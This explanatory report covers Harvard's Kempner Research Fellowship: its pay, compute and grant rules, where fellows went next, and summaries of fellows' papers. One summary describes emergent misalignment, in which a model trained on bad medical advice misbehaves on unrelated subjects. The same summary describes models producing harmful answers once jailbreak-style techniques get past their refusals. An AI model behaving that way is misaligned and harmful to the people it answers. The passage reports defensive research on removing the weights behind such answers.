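# The Kempner Research Fellowship at Harvard

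## What is the Kempner Research Fellowship, and how independent are its fellows?

The Kempner Research Fellowship is a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard University for scientists who study intelligence in brains, machines or both. It pays people who have recently finished a Ph.D. to follow their own research plans for up to three years. The Kempner Institute for the Study of Natural and Artificial Intelligence runs the programme and has named thirty fellows since 2023. AI safety is not among the subjects listed in the call for applications, but some of what fellows study, such as how deep learning works, also matters to safety researchers.

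The institute was founded with a $500 million donation from Mark Zuckerberg, the co-founder of Facebook, and Priscilla Chan (Martinez and Mezitis, 2023, *Harvard's Kempner Institute Expands Academic Computing Cluster, Adds Nearly 400 GPUs*). Its premise is that "the fields of natural and artificial intelligence are intimately interconnected" (John, 2026, *Announcing 2026 Kempner Institute Research Fellows*). The institute expects the next generation of AI to need the principles that brains use for fast, flexible reasoning, and theories developed for AI to help explain brains. Much of its appeal to researchers is compute, the processor time needed to train and study AI models. Its cluster grew from 144 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) in spring 2023 to 528 that autumn and 1,144 with the spring 2026 expansion (Kempner Institute, *Kempner AI Cluster*). The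 cluster's reported speed is 1.79 exaFLOPS, or 1.79 billion billion operations a second (John, 2026, *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard*). That is a theoretical peak for low-precision arithmetic, and real jobs run slower.

### The post and its terms

A postdoctoral researcher, or postdoc, is a scientist who has a Ph.D. and holds a temporary research job, usually before moving to a faculty post or a job in industry. Typically, a professor hires the postdoc with grant money and expects them to work on the project described in the grant. The postdoc may have considerable freedom in choosing methods but little say over the research question.

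The Kempner Institute pays its fellows' salaries, so they don't depend on a professor's grant. Each fellow arrives with a research plan and a choice of mentors, who are Harvard faculty members that advise the fellow but don't set the agenda. Pehlevan's early call for applications, *Kempner Institute Fellowships at Harvard University*, promised that fellows would "independently set their research agenda" and strongly encouraged them to work between fields and with Harvard's experts. The institute still describes the post in nearly the same words.

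The Kempner Institute also uses the title "fellow" for two other groups. Its *Graduate Fellowship* supports Harvard Ph.D. students, and its *Kempner AI Fellows Program* hires people with a bachelor's or master's degree, for a year at a time, to work on the institute's investigators' projects. The AI fellows are the ones with something like an ordinary research job. In one of these posts, advertised as *Fellow in AI/ML for Cellular and Protein Computational Biology*, the holder works "under the direction of" an investigator.

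Research fellows get a salary, research money, office space, compute, and help from the institute's engineers. Their work should be computational. *Kempner Institute for the Study of Natural & Artificial Intelligence*, a funding notice from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, rules out a focus on bench work. A neuroscientist could therefore use the fellowship to model recordings of neurons, but making the recordings could not be the main project.

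The advertised salary was $100,000 a year in Pehlevan's call and again in 2026, so it has fallen in real terms. Pehlevan's message is undated, but it probably belongs to the round that chose the 2023 cohort, in late 2022 or early 2023, because the Kempner Institute was already inviting applications for the "next cohort" by a deadline of 9 October 2023. If the two offers were four years apart and inflation averaged 3% a year, the institute would have had to offer about $112,600 in 2026 to match its first salary. The exact loss depends on the price index and the date of the first call.

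The research allowance has also stayed at up to $10,000 a year, from Pehlevan's call through Kempner Institute's *Kempner Research Fellow Fund Guidelines* (2024) and the 2025 and 2026 editions. It covers conference travel, publication costs, books, software and paid access to AI models. The allowance renews on 1 July, and any unspent money lapses. In 2024 the institute would contribute up to $2,500 towards a non-standard laptop, and fellows could buy extra monitors with the allowance. In 2026 the institute instead supplies a standard laptop and monitors, and fellows can't buy either with the allowance.

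### Applying for a September 2027 start

The Kempner Institute's *Research Fellow* advertises the most recent round of posts, which begin in September 2027. Applicants must receive their Ph.D. no earlier than 1 September 2024 and no later than 1 September 2027, so someone in the last year of a doctorate can apply.

The main application document is a research proposal of at most three pages, or 1,500 words without references, on the work the applicant would do at the institute. Applicants also submit a CV and a two-page personal statement that covers their Ph.D. research, its fit with the institute's areas and their likely role in the institute's community. They propose two or three mentors, who can be any current Harvard faculty members working on machine learning, AI or computational neurobiology, including those outside the institute. Three referees send letters directly to the institute,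 which treats an application as incomplete until all three arrive.

Applications were due by 6 p.m. Eastern time on 1 October 2026. The institute scheduled online presentations for 12, 13, 19 and 20 November, in which candidates described their past and proposed work before interviews with its members. It considers late applications only if places remain, and unsuccessful candidates may reapply once.

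The institute doesn't give applicant numbers in the advertisement or in its announcement of the 2026 cohort, so it is difficult to say how hard the fellowship is to win.

### What a fellow can decide alone

Fellows are mostly free to choose their own research questions. The institute's August 2026 guidelines don't give mentors or directors the power to assign topics. Fellows do face limits on compute, staff, outside money, data and time away, even though the institute has already read and approved of their plans.

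Compute is likely to be the first limit a fellow meets. The Kempner Institute (2024) restricted the cluster to work that fits its mission, and it can withdraw access from anyone who uses it for something else. A fellow whose interests moved away from intelligence would therefore keep the salary but could lose access to the cluster. Under the same rules, written for the 2024–25 academic year, research fellows as a group received 11% of the cluster's capacity, while 70% went to the directors, the institute's investigators and those associate faculty who had helped pay for hardware. If the 11% still applied to the enlarged cluster, the current fellows would share the equivalent of about 126 GPUs. Each fellow has the same fixed share. According to the Kempner Institute's *Governance & Fairshare*, the scheduling system evens out use over several months, so a fellow can exceed that share for a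 while and then wait longer in the queue.

Under the 2024–25 rules, a fellow whose project needs hundreds of GPUs at once must ask a committee for a reservation, and the committee's decision is final. The institute's engineers join approved projects of this kind. For other projects, they mainly offer advice in office hours.

Fellows cannot build much of a research group either. The Kempner Institute (2026) encourages them to start a "lab" of up to two people in their second year, normally Harvard undergraduates, but its directors must approve before a fellow recruits anyone. Undergraduates are paid $18 an hour, so the whole $10,000 allowance covers about 555 hours, or one student working the term-time maximum of 20 hours a week for about 28 weeks, with nothing left for conferences. Computing jobs that students run on the cluster also count against the fellow's own share. To employ a research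 assistant or a software engineer, a fellow has to win a grant.

### Grants and the bonus rule

The Kempner Institute encourages fellows to apply for grants, but they cannot submit applications on their own. Under the institute's *Kemper Research Fellow Grant Guidelines* (2026), a fellow must submit the draft science and a final budget for internal review three weeks before the funder's deadline. After that review, the fellow may refine the text but should not make major changes to the aims and cannot change the budget. Harvard's Office of Sponsored Programs then needs the complete application at least five full business days before the deadline. University review applies even when a collaborator elsewhere submits the grant and the fellow receives no money. The guidelines list no scientific grounds for rejecting a proposal, so on paper the review is a check on budgets and compliance.

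A grant can also raise the fellow's own pay. If it covers more than half of the base salary, the fellow may qualify for a bonus of up to $15,000 for each year of the appointment, payable when the award ends. Federal money for salary does not count. The 2026 guidelines refer fellows to a separate template for the calculation, but Kempner Institute's *Kemper Research Fellow Grant Guidelines* (2024) printed a formula for what was then a salary increase:

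new salary = base salary + (salary paid by the grant − half of base salary), up to $115,000.

On a $100,000 salary, the old ceiling allows an increase of $15,000, the same as the present cap. This suggests that the calculation hasn't changed, and the table assumes it hasn't. Each grant is a yearly amount towards the fellow's salary.

| Grant | Share of salary | Eligible for a bonus in 2026? | Bonus by the 2024 formula |
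|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000, private | 60% | Yes | $10,000 |
| $45,000, private | 45% | No, below half | $0 |
| $60,000, federal | 60% | No, federal money | $0 |

Grant money replaces salary that the institute would otherwise pay. The first grant cuts the institute's cost from $100,000 to $40,000, and the bonus raises it to $50,000. With the second grant, the institute pays $55,000. The federal grant saves the most, because the institute pays $40,000 and owes no bonus, but the fellow who won that grant gets no extra pay. A fellow would need $65,000 a year of private salary support to get the full $15,000 bonus.

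The 2024 edition had no federal exclusion, only a warning about grants that commit a set share of the holder's time. The exclusion was in force by the time of the Kempner Institute's *Kemper Research Fellow Grant Guidelines* (2025). Fellows can still seek federal grants and use them to pay for research, but the rule gives them a personal reason to try a private foundation first. This puts mild pressure on fellows whose topics a federal agency would fund more readily.

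### Open data and outside work

The open-science rules come closest to limiting what a fellow can study. The 2026 grant guidelines bar fellows from using any of the institute's resources, including the cluster, for a project whose data cannot be released. Data that anyone can obtain by registering on a website are generally acceptable, but not data that require an individually negotiated agreement with their owner. A fellow who wanted to study a company's private chat logs would therefore probably have to do it somewhere else. As an exception, fellows may keep data that need protection, such as records of human subjects, under controlled access, but the cluster cannot hold anything that Harvard places at security level 3 or above.

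The Kempner Institute's *Open Science Policies* (January 2023) add duties at publication: a public preprint no later than the first submission to a journal, open data, and code under a permissive licence. It is not entirely clear which research these duties cover. Under the policies, a salary from the institute does not by itself make research "Kempner-funded", but the institute's *Guidance on Outside Activities During Kempner Fellowship* (2026) requires fellows to make any work they do at the institute freely available on publication. The difference matters little in practice for most fellows, because computational research at this scale depends on the cluster, which has its own open-science condition.

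Openness also complicates fellows' work for companies. Fellows hold full-time posts and need approval for any consulting, paid or not. They must do it in their own time, without using Harvard's GPUs, its students or unpublished results from the fellowship. A fellow whose whole salary comes from grants may not consult at all. For longer work in industry, the institute will consider unpaid leave of up to six months, starting in the second year. The mentors and programme leaders must agree that the leave will not harm the fellow's research, so here mentors do have a kind of veto. The three-year limit keeps running during the leave, and the institute warns that a company may own whatever the fellow makes there and refuse to let the fellow bring it back to Harvard.

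### What a union contract could change

The institute also warns in the grant guidelines that union negotiations may affect the bonus. The union, Harvard Academic Workers-United Auto Workers, represents about 2,500 non-tenure-track academic staff, including lecturers and postdocs, and has sought a first contract since September 2024. Members went on strike on 10 November 2026 and voted a week later to return without a contract, after the university doubled its proposed immediate raise from 3.5% to 7%, as The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Academic Workers End Strike Without a Contract* (2026) reported. The offer also included a one-time 1.5% bonus and 3.5% raises in each of the next three years, according to Gibson's *Harvard Academic Workers Call Off Strike* (2026). The two sides set their next bargaining session for 1 December.

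If that offer became a contract and covered Kempner fellows, a $100,000 salary would rise immediately to $107,000, then to about $118,600 after the three later raises. The first raise would recover a little over half of the loss in the 3% inflation example. It would also raise the bonus threshold, which is half of salary under the 2024 formula, from $50,000 to $53,500, so a $60,000 private grant would bring a bonus of $6,500 instead of $10,000.

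The contract would probably cover Kempner fellows, but this is not certain. Harvard University's *Harvard Academic Workers Union (HAW-UAW)* defines the membership as non-tenure-track employees who do research and teaching in certain schools, including the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, where the institute advertises the fellowship. The institute also makes the grant bonus conditional on union rules, which would be strange if fellows were outside the union. But neither side names Kempner fellows, and the university wants to exclude hundreds of postdocs who live on stipends, arguing that they are not employees. That dispute was among the issues still unresolved when the strike began, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Academic Workers Will Strike Tuesday After Final Bargaining Session Ends* (2026). The exclusion seems unlikely to affect fellows who draw a salary from Harvard, but it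 might affect any who brought a stipend from an outside funder.

Harvard Academic Workers says its members might also fight for two other aims that bear more directly on independence: the right to act as principal investigator, the person formally in charge of a grant, and rights over the intellectual property in their research. Neither was among the main disputes remaining in November. The union's *HAW-UAW Bargaining Platform* also calls for an end to fixed caps on the length of appointments. The tentative agreement on that point creates a career ladder for lecturers, and the institute's rule against extending a fellowship past three years remains in place.

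## Who has been chosen, and where did they go next?

The institute has chosen thirty research fellows in four cohorts: eight in 2023, five in 2024, eleven in 2025 and six in 2026. Each announcement included a short profile of every fellow in the cohort. The Kempner Institute (2023, 2024) published the first thirteen profiles. John wrote the next eleven in *Announcing 2025 Kempner Institute Research Fellows* (2025) and another six in 2026.

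### Fields of the four cohorts

The table groups fellows by what they mainly wanted to explain or build when the institute announced them. A fellow who builds AI models to explain how people learn is therefore listed under brain and cognition, and one who borrows ideas from animals to improve software is listed under agents, which are programs that choose actions. Theory of learning covers general, mostly mathematical accounts of how AI models learn. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model, and generative models produce new images, text or other data.

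| Cohort | Brain and cognition | Theory of learning | Language models and interpretability | Vision, agents and generative models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Wilka Carvalho, Jennifer Hu, Ilenna Jones, T. Anderson Keller | Eran Malach | Naomi Saphra, Binxu Wang | David Brandfonbrener |
| 2024 | None | Bingbin Liu | Thomas Fel, Isabel Papadimitriou | Noor Sajid, Aaron Walsman |
| 2025 | Elom Amematsro, David Clark, William Dorrell, Richard Hakim, Gizem Ozdil, Greta Tuckute | Alexandru Damian | Hadas Orgad | Ruojin Cai, Mark Goldstein, Gabriel Poesia |
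| 2026 | Raja Marjieh | Marco Fumero, Audrey Huang | None | Jieneng Chen, Yinuo Ren, Anne Wu |

Several fellows could go in another column. Wang studied both the visual cortex and image generators, and is listed under interpretability because Wang's profile gives that as the focus. Hu's profile is about language in the mind and brain, although much of her work as a fellow was on language models. Poesia, who develops software that proves mathematical theorems, fits his column least well. He is listed under agents because his software learns partly by trial and error.

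Brain and cognition is the largest group, with eleven fellows. It includes half of the 2023 cohort, nobody from 2024, six of the eleven fellows from 2025 and one of the six from 2026. Some of this variation depends on how fellows are classified. Sajid, for example, models biological decision-making, but mainly to build more adaptable agents. Counting her under brain and cognition would give the 2024 cohort one fellow in the group, but the group's share would still be much larger in 2023 and 2025 than in the other two years.

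Vision, agents and generative models went from one of eight fellows to three of six. Although the table's cell for language models is empty in 2026, Huang studies the mathematics behind the later stages of their training and Wu builds conversational models. The cohorts are so small that two or three different choices would have changed the pattern. The announcements also don't give the applicants' fields, so the changes could reflect who applied as much as what the institute wanted.

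Orgad is the only one of the thirty whose profile is mainly about the safety of AI models. She studies their internal mechanisms to reduce harmful behaviour, including false statements, bias, privacy violations and unsafe outputs. A few other profiles touch on the subject. Hu's lists advancing AI safely as one of her two goals, Saphra wanted AI systems to be interpretable and controllable, and Ren wants the same for generative models. Liu planned to study how reliable models are in use. Wang and Fel work on interpretability, which safety researchers also use, but their profiles connect it with vision and the brain.

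Searching profiles for safety vocabulary would overcount the fellows who work on AI safety. In Brandfonbrener's profile, "control" appears to mean the engineering problem of choosing a system's actions, not keeping a powerful AI in check. Fel's interest in how models "align" with human vision is about whether models and people see in similar ways.

### Where the fellows went

Eleven fellows appear to have left by the end of September 2026, five of them directly for faculty posts. The institute's first farewell article about research fellows who became professors, dated 18 June 2025 in the Kempner Institute's *Community News*, covered Hu and Papadimitriou. The institute reported that Hu left for an assistant professorship in cognitive science at Johns Hopkins University, starting that July, and Papadimitriou for one in linguistics at the University of British Columbia, starting in September.

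A year later, John (2026) announced two more moves in *Kempner Institute Celebrates Research Fellows Naomi Saphra and Alex Damian*. Saphra was to join Boston University's Faculty of Computing & Data Sciences on 1 July 2026. Damian was to start at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that autumn, with a joint appointment in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science. Poesia followed in September as an assistant professor of computer science and engineering at the University of Michigan.

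The Kempner Institute's (2026) farewell article about Poesia also covered Keller and Carvalho. Keller left to become a Simons Fellow in Neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a biology research centre in New York State. Carvalho left to join the company Percepta as a research scientist in reinforcement learning, the training of AI by trial and reward, and will move to Vanderbilt University's computer science department in two years.

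Two other members of the 2023 cohort had moved to large technology companies by October 2025. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Dhillon, Brandfonbrener and Agarwal, 2025) lists Brandfonbrener's affiliation as Meta. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) lists Malach's as Apple, with a company e-mail address. Malach's paper includes a proof about the limits of a class of AI models, so he seems to have continued the kind of theory he had planned to do at Harvard.

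An affiliation on a paper is weaker evidence of a move than a job announcement. Either man could have been on unpaid leave from Harvard when his paper appeared, but a permanent move seems more likely because neither paper also lists a Harvard affiliation.

Compute may be one of the attractions of a company like Meta. The study by Dhillon and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. If the Kempner fellows' combined share of the cluster is still about 126 GPUs, they would have to run all of them nonstop for more than four months to match that, ignoring differences between chips. This is only a guess, and Brandfonbrener may have moved for quite different reasons.

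On 21 September 2026 the Kempner Institute (2026) announced that Clark and Wang would leave that month. Their next jobs are unconfirmed. Wang had started in the autumn of 2023, according to the Kempner Institute's *Binxu Wang*, and so had stayed for about the full three years. Clark, a theoretical neuroscientist who came from a Ph.D. at Columbia University, had been a fellow for only about a year.

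The other nineteen fellows have no documented departure. Jones was in the 2023 cohort, so the three-year limit suggests that she has left too, but her next job is also unconfirmed. Fel, Liu, Sajid and Walsman could stay into 2027, but they have had enough time to find other posts, so the lack of a farewell article is weak evidence that they are still at Harvard. It is somewhat stronger evidence for the remaining eight members of the 2025 cohort and the six from 2026, whom the table counts as presumably still there.

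| First job after the fellowship | Fellows | All cohorts | 2023 cohort only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | Hu, Papadimitriou, Saphra, Damian, Poesia | 5 | 2 |
| Other academic | Keller | 1 | 1 |
| Industry | Brandfonbrener, Malach, Carvalho | 3 | 3 |
| Presumably still at the institute | Eight from 2025, six from 2026 | 14 | 0 |
| Unknown | Clark, Fel, Jones, Liu, Sajid, Walsman, Wang | 7 | 2 |

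Five of the nine known first jobs are faculty posts, or six if Carvalho's future post at Vanderbilt counts. That share probably overstates how often fellows become faculty, because it includes people who left the later cohorts early but not their colleagues who haven't yet looked for a job. All three early leavers whose destinations are known took faculty posts.

The 2023 cohort gives a fairer picture, since its three years should be over. Of the six members whose next jobs are known, three went first to companies, two to faculty posts and one to Cold Spring Harbor. The next jobs of the other two, Jones and Wang, are not known, so between two and four of the eight went straight into faculty jobs. Companies seem at least as important a destination as universities for the fellows who have had time to finish, though eight people are too few to predict what later cohorts will do.

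### Why the farewell articles favour academic moves

The farewell articles make the fellowship look more like a route to a professorship than it has been. They give destinations for seven fellows, all of whom had an academic post lined up. The evidence of where Brandfonbrener and Malach went comes from their papers instead. Carvalho's job at the company Percepta is mentioned well down the page, under a subheading about three fellows leaving for "academic roles".

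This is unsurprising for a university institute. A new professorship is an achievement the institute can share with another university, and it usually has a public title and start date. A company job may have neither, and some fellows may prefer not to publicise one. Clark and Wang also got a farewell article, so the institute doesn't reserve such articles for new professors. If either went to a company, the bias would be smaller than it looks.

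Papers have a different bias, because they show moves to companies only when the person continues to publish, as Malach did at Apple. A fellow who joined a secretive laboratory or a small start-up could easily be missing from both kinds of source, so the seven unknown outcomes may well include more industry jobs than the known ones.

### Did some fellows already have jobs when they arrived?

Damian, Poesia and Clark all left about a year after the institute announced their cohort on 16 July 2025. Damian's fellowship ended on 30 June 2026, Poesia's in August and Clark's in September. Papadimitriou's stay was also short. The institute named her in April 2024, and her job in British Columbia was due to begin 17 months later.

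One explanation is that some of them had already accepted faculty jobs and used the fellowship to fill the time before they started. Universities often let new professors delay their start by a year or so. Carvalho has a longer delay of this kind at Vanderbilt, although he will spend it at a company. But neither John nor the Kempner Institute gives the date of Damian's or Poesia's offer, so there is no direct evidence that either had a job lined up when he arrived at Harvard. No later job has been confirmed yet for Clark.

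The other explanation is that Damian and Poesia found the jobs after they arrived. American universities tend to advertise faculty posts in the autumn and make offers in the winter and spring, for a start later that year. A fellow who arrived in the summer or autumn of 2025 and wanted to be a professor by the next autumn would have had to apply almost at once, mainly on the strength of Ph.D. work. The fellowship might still have helped, because it is a competitive award and Harvard mentors can write references. But on either explanation, the two fellows' research at Harvard probably did little to help them get the offers.

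A bridge year can still be valuable. New professors have to teach, recruit students and raise money, so a year without those duties is a good time to start something new. Damian worked with four collaborators at the institute on how language models train, and Poesia worked with two of its faculty members on software that can be checked for errors. Harvard also gets some research from the year, but the institute loses a fellow it could have kept for two more years.

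### Did the fellowship cause the placements?

It is hard to tell how much the fellowship helped the careers even of fellows who stayed longer. The institute chooses people who already have strong records, and it judges them on much the same evidence as university hiring committees do. If it chooses well, its fellows should do well on the job market even if the fellowship adds nothing.

Clark, for example, has a physics and computer science degree from Berkeley, held a research job at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and did his doctorate with the theoretical neuroscientist Larry Abbott (Kempner Institute, *David Clark*). Someone with that record would have had good options without the fellowship. Universities and companies have also had high demand for AI researchers since 2023, which would raise the placement rate of almost any programme in the field.

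The fellows' own accounts offer some evidence that the fellowship changed their research. Hu told the Kempner Institute that it had helped her "build collaborations that I wouldn't have normally thought of doing", and Saphra praised "a dizzying level of intellectual freedom". These comments fit the independence the institute advertises. But both women made them for articles in which their employer celebrated their success, and neither said the fellowship had won her the job. Fellows who had a worse time, or left without a post, would be less likely to appear in such an article.

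A better test would compare fellows with finalists who weren't chosen. The two groups would have similar records, so a difference in their later jobs would more likely be due to the fellowship. The comparison would still need several more cohorts to detect anything but a large effect, and some of the unsuccessful finalists would have gone to equally good fellowships elsewhere. It would also have to follow everyone for several years. Counting only first jobs puts Carvalho in industry, but a count in 2029 would probably put him at Vanderbilt.

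## What have fellows found out about AI systems and brains?

Five papers illustrate the range of the fellows' research. Naomi Saphra and Hadas Orgad studied the inner workings of language models, and Wilka Carvalho studied how people and software prepare for tasks they haven't been given yet. T. Anderson Keller worked on networks that process moving images, and Binxu Wang on neurons in the visual system of monkeys. The fellows' shares of the work vary a lot, from Keller, who wrote alone, to Saphra, who was the last of six authors.

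### Which questions will a language model get wrong?

Language models make mistakes in places people don't expect, so developers have to write and run many test questions to find them. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether they could predict these mistakes from a model's internals before running it on the questions.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Concepts correspond roughly to directions in that space. A model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so some directions lie close together. This does little harm when the model is using only one of two neighbouring concepts, but the team hypothesized that mistakes become likely when answering a question requires both.

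They tested this with two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, which requires a model to combine "author of *1984*" with "birth year of George Orwell". The team kept only questions where the model could answer both parts. They ran the two simple questions separately, recorded the arrow at the end of each, and subtracted the average arrow for similar prompts, which would otherwise dominate the comparison. Then they measured the angle between the two resulting arrows. For two arrows, their interference score is half the absolute cosine of the angle: 0 at a right angle, 0.25 at 60 degrees and 0.5 if the arrows lie along the same line.

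In Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, accuracy on the two-step questions fell as the score rose, with a correlation of −0.855. That correlation is across groups of questions sorted by score, which averages out much of the noise, so the score probably predicts accuracy on a single question less well than −0.855 suggests. Two other models, OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, showed a similar pattern.

The score also predicted which facts a model would fail to recall in another language. For this test, Lu and colleagues compared the arrow for a fact in English with a set of directions typical of the other language, so they didn't need to translate the question. The method beat a simple baseline in every case except Chinese on Qwen. Qwen was trained on a lot of Chinese, so it may store some facts directly in that language and have nothing to combine. This explanation fits the theory, but the team proposed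 it only after seeing the result.

A developer could use the score to decide which test questions to write or translate first. But the score covers only failures to combine concepts a model has already learned. The evidence from language models is also correlational, so something else might both make two concepts hard to combine and make their directions more similar. The models studied are far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026.

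Saphra's contribution is hard to separate from the others'. The last author on a computer science paper is often a senior researcher who advised on the project, and the first author, Jennifer Meng Lu, did the work at Brown University. John credits Saphra with contributing to the collaboration, and the author list doesn't support a stronger claim.

### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines what produces the harmful answer when a model fails to refuse. Orgad is the first of seven authors and the corresponding author, so this was much more clearly a fellow's own project.

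The team compares its method to lesion studies, in which neurologists infer what a brain region does from the abilities patients lose when it is damaged. In a language model, the equivalent of damage is setting some of its weights to zero. Weights are the billions of numbers a model learns in training.

To choose which weights to set to zero, the team collected harmful answers from versions of the models whose safeguards no longer worked. They scored each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, the rate at which the model's loss changes with that weight. The loss is higher when the model gives the harmful answer a lower probability. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.1, so setting it to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer roughly 10% less likely. The team also scored the weights on ordinary tasks, kept those that mattered for them,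 and set to zero the remaining weights that contributed most to the harmful answers.

The team needed to remove only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 of the 8 billion in Llama 3.1 8B. Harmful answers fell sharply in all three main models, even under techniques that normally get past refusals. Removing random weights of similar size didn't have this effect. Weights that the team found using only requests for malware also mattered for hate speech and instructions on physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answer seem to depend on some of the same weights.

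The altered models could still recognise a harmful request and explain why it was dangerous. This suggests producing harmful text and understanding it depend on partly different weights. Orgad and colleagues also compared versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B, saved at successive points in its training. They could reduce harmful answers separately from refusals only after the stage that trains the model to favour better answers over worse ones. Safety training may therefore reorganise a model more deeply than the fragility of its refusals suggests.

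The same method also worked against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor medical advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Removing a different small set of weights before that training reduced the bad behavior on unrelated subjects, though the model still learned to give the bad advice.

The repair had side effects and was easy to undo. The altered models followed instructions less well and refused some harmless questions about money. Retraining them on harmful examples restored much of the lost ability, so the knowledge must still have been in the models. The team says the results provide "insight rather than a deployable defense".

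### Practising tasks before anyone sets them

Someone who walks to a new coffee shop may pass the turn for a grocery store and need groceries the next day. They could plan the trip from scratch, which is flexible but slow. Habits are quicker but exist only for trips the person has already made. In *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems*, Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025) proposed an intermediate strategy in which people, after one task, simulate others that were within reach and store the results. The paper later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (Kempner Institute, *Research Roundup*, 2026).

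The team turned this idea into an algorithm called Multitask Preplay. For each goal, the algorithm stores a value for every action, equal to the expected future reward discounted for each step of delay. Suppose reaching the grocery earns a reward of 1, and each step of delay multiplies that reward by 0.9. The turning is three steps from home on the way to the coffee shop, and the grocery is two steps beyond the turning.

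The agent has never been to the grocery, so after the coffee trip its stored values for groceries are still zero. It then replays the trip and, at the turning, simulates the two steps to the grocery, giving the first a value of 0.9. Learning carries this value back along the three steps to home, so the first step from home towards the turning is now worth 0.9 × 0.9³, or about 0.66. When someone later asks for groceries, the agent can look up the best first step without planning.

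Stored answers can also be out of date. If a four-step shortcut opened, it would be worth 0.73, but an agent relying on its old values would still take the five-step route. If people learn this way, we would expect them to make the same kind of mistake.

Carvalho and colleagues tested this in simple mazes with 100 people per experiment. Participants learned to fetch some objects and then had to fetch a new one nearby. In one experiment, a shortcut reduced the best route from 61 steps to 55, but people reused part of the old path 62.8% of the time. Multitask Preplay did so 99.5% of the time. Of two standard planning algorithms, one reused the path 39% of the time and the other never did.

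The team concludes that its algorithm, Multitask Preplay, matches people best, but this result alone doesn't establish that. People were 24 percentage points above the nearer planning algorithm and 37 below Multitask Preplay, so they may have mixed the two strategies. Their response times are better evidence. People made their first move faster from a familiar spot 56 steps from the goal than from an unfamiliar one 44 steps away, which would be surprising if they were planning both routes from scratch. The difference was small, about 6% if the paper uses natural logarithms, and familiar surroundings might speed people up however they plan.

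The researchers then tested people in Craftax, a two-dimensional game in the style of Minecraft. People reused old paths about 67% of the time, whether or not they knew which stone they would later have to find. In a separate test, the team trained software agents in up to 512 worlds and tried them in 10,000 new ones. Multitask Preplay generalised best as the number of training worlds grew, even though it had 1 million training steps and the methods that don't simulate experience had 10 million.

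The team gave these agents a perfect simulator of the game, which was an important advantage over people. An agent in the real world would have to learn its simulator from experience, and its imagined trips would be wrong whenever the simulator was. Carvalho, the first of four authors, helped conceive the model and ran all the experiments and simulations.

### A memory that moves with the image

A network is equivariant if changing its input in a certain way changes its output in a matching way. For a shift, the condition is:

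network(shifted image) = shifted network(image).

If a picture of a cat moves three pixels to the right, an equivariant network's map of the cat's edges moves by the same amount, so the network doesn't have to learn about cats again in every position. Many image networks already have this property for still pictures, and *Flow Equivariant Recurrent Neural Networks* (Keller, 2025) extended it to steady motion.

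Recurrent networks process video one frame at a time and combine each frame with a memory of the earlier ones. Keller proved that the usual equivariant versions generally stop being equivariant when the image moves, because the memory lags behind. In the simplest example, a network just adds each new frame to its memory while a bright dot moves one pixel per frame, so the memory still contains the dot at its earlier positions.

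| Frame | Position of dot | Ordinary memory | Memory that moves one pixel per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 at position 0 | 1 at position 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 at positions 0 and 1 | 2 at position 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 at positions 0, 1 and 2 | 3 at position 2 |

A still dot would leave a single 3 in the ordinary memory. The moving dot leaves a trail, so the network has to treat it as a different kind of input. In the last column, the memory shifts by one pixel before each new frame arrives, so the dot builds up as if it were standing still.

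The velocity isn't known in advance, so Keller's design keeps a copy of the memory for each velocity in a chosen set. Information about an object moving at one of those velocities builds up in the matching copy. All the copies use the same weights, so what the network learns at one velocity also applies at the others.

In tests with pairs of moving handwritten digits, the network was given ten frames and predicted the next ten. Its mean squared error was 0.00015, about 54 times lower than the 0.0081 of an ordinary recurrent network with the same number of weights. For rotating digits, its error was six to seven times lower. The network also handled speeds that were missing from its training, and its predictions for sliding digits stayed accurate well beyond the ten frames it had trained on.

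The gain on real video was smaller. On clips of people doing things like walking and waving, with artificial camera motion added, the network named the action correctly 71.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the ordinary network. Results varied by three or four points between training runs, so this advantage is less certain than the one for digits.

Memory use is the main limitation. Covering every whole-pixel velocity up to two pixels per frame in each direction takes 25 copies, and covering velocities up to four takes 81. The theory also assumes steady motion, so a car that brakes would fit it only approximately. Keller is the sole author and thanks the institute for the "opportunity to independently pursue the development of this work".

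### Finding the pictures that excite a neuron

A neuron's tuning is the way its activity depends on what the animal sees. One neuron might fire most for a vertical edge, another for a patch of red. Neuroscientists usually measure tuning by showing an animal pictures they have chosen. A neuron that fires at a cat may be responding to a curve or colour that the cat shares with many other things. Wang told the Harvard Gazette that calling it a cat neuron can be "a trap" (*Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, 2026).

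Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used image generators to search far more widely. They recorded from three areas of the visual cortex in two macaque monkeys: V1, where visual processing in the cortex begins, V4, an intermediate area, and the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT), a later area involved in recognising objects. Each experiment focused on one recording site, usually a small cluster of neurons, and went as follows:

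1. Two generators each made a batch of pictures. DeePSim made texture-like patterns, and BigGAN made realistic pictures of objects.
2. The monkey saw each picture for a tenth of a second while an electrode measured the firing rate.
3. A search algorithm used the firing rates as scores and adjusted each generator's inputs to make pictures that might score higher.
4. The cycle repeated for 10 to 60 rounds, with a separate search for each generator.

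A search succeeded if the site fired significantly more by the end than in the first two rounds. Results differed sharply between areas.

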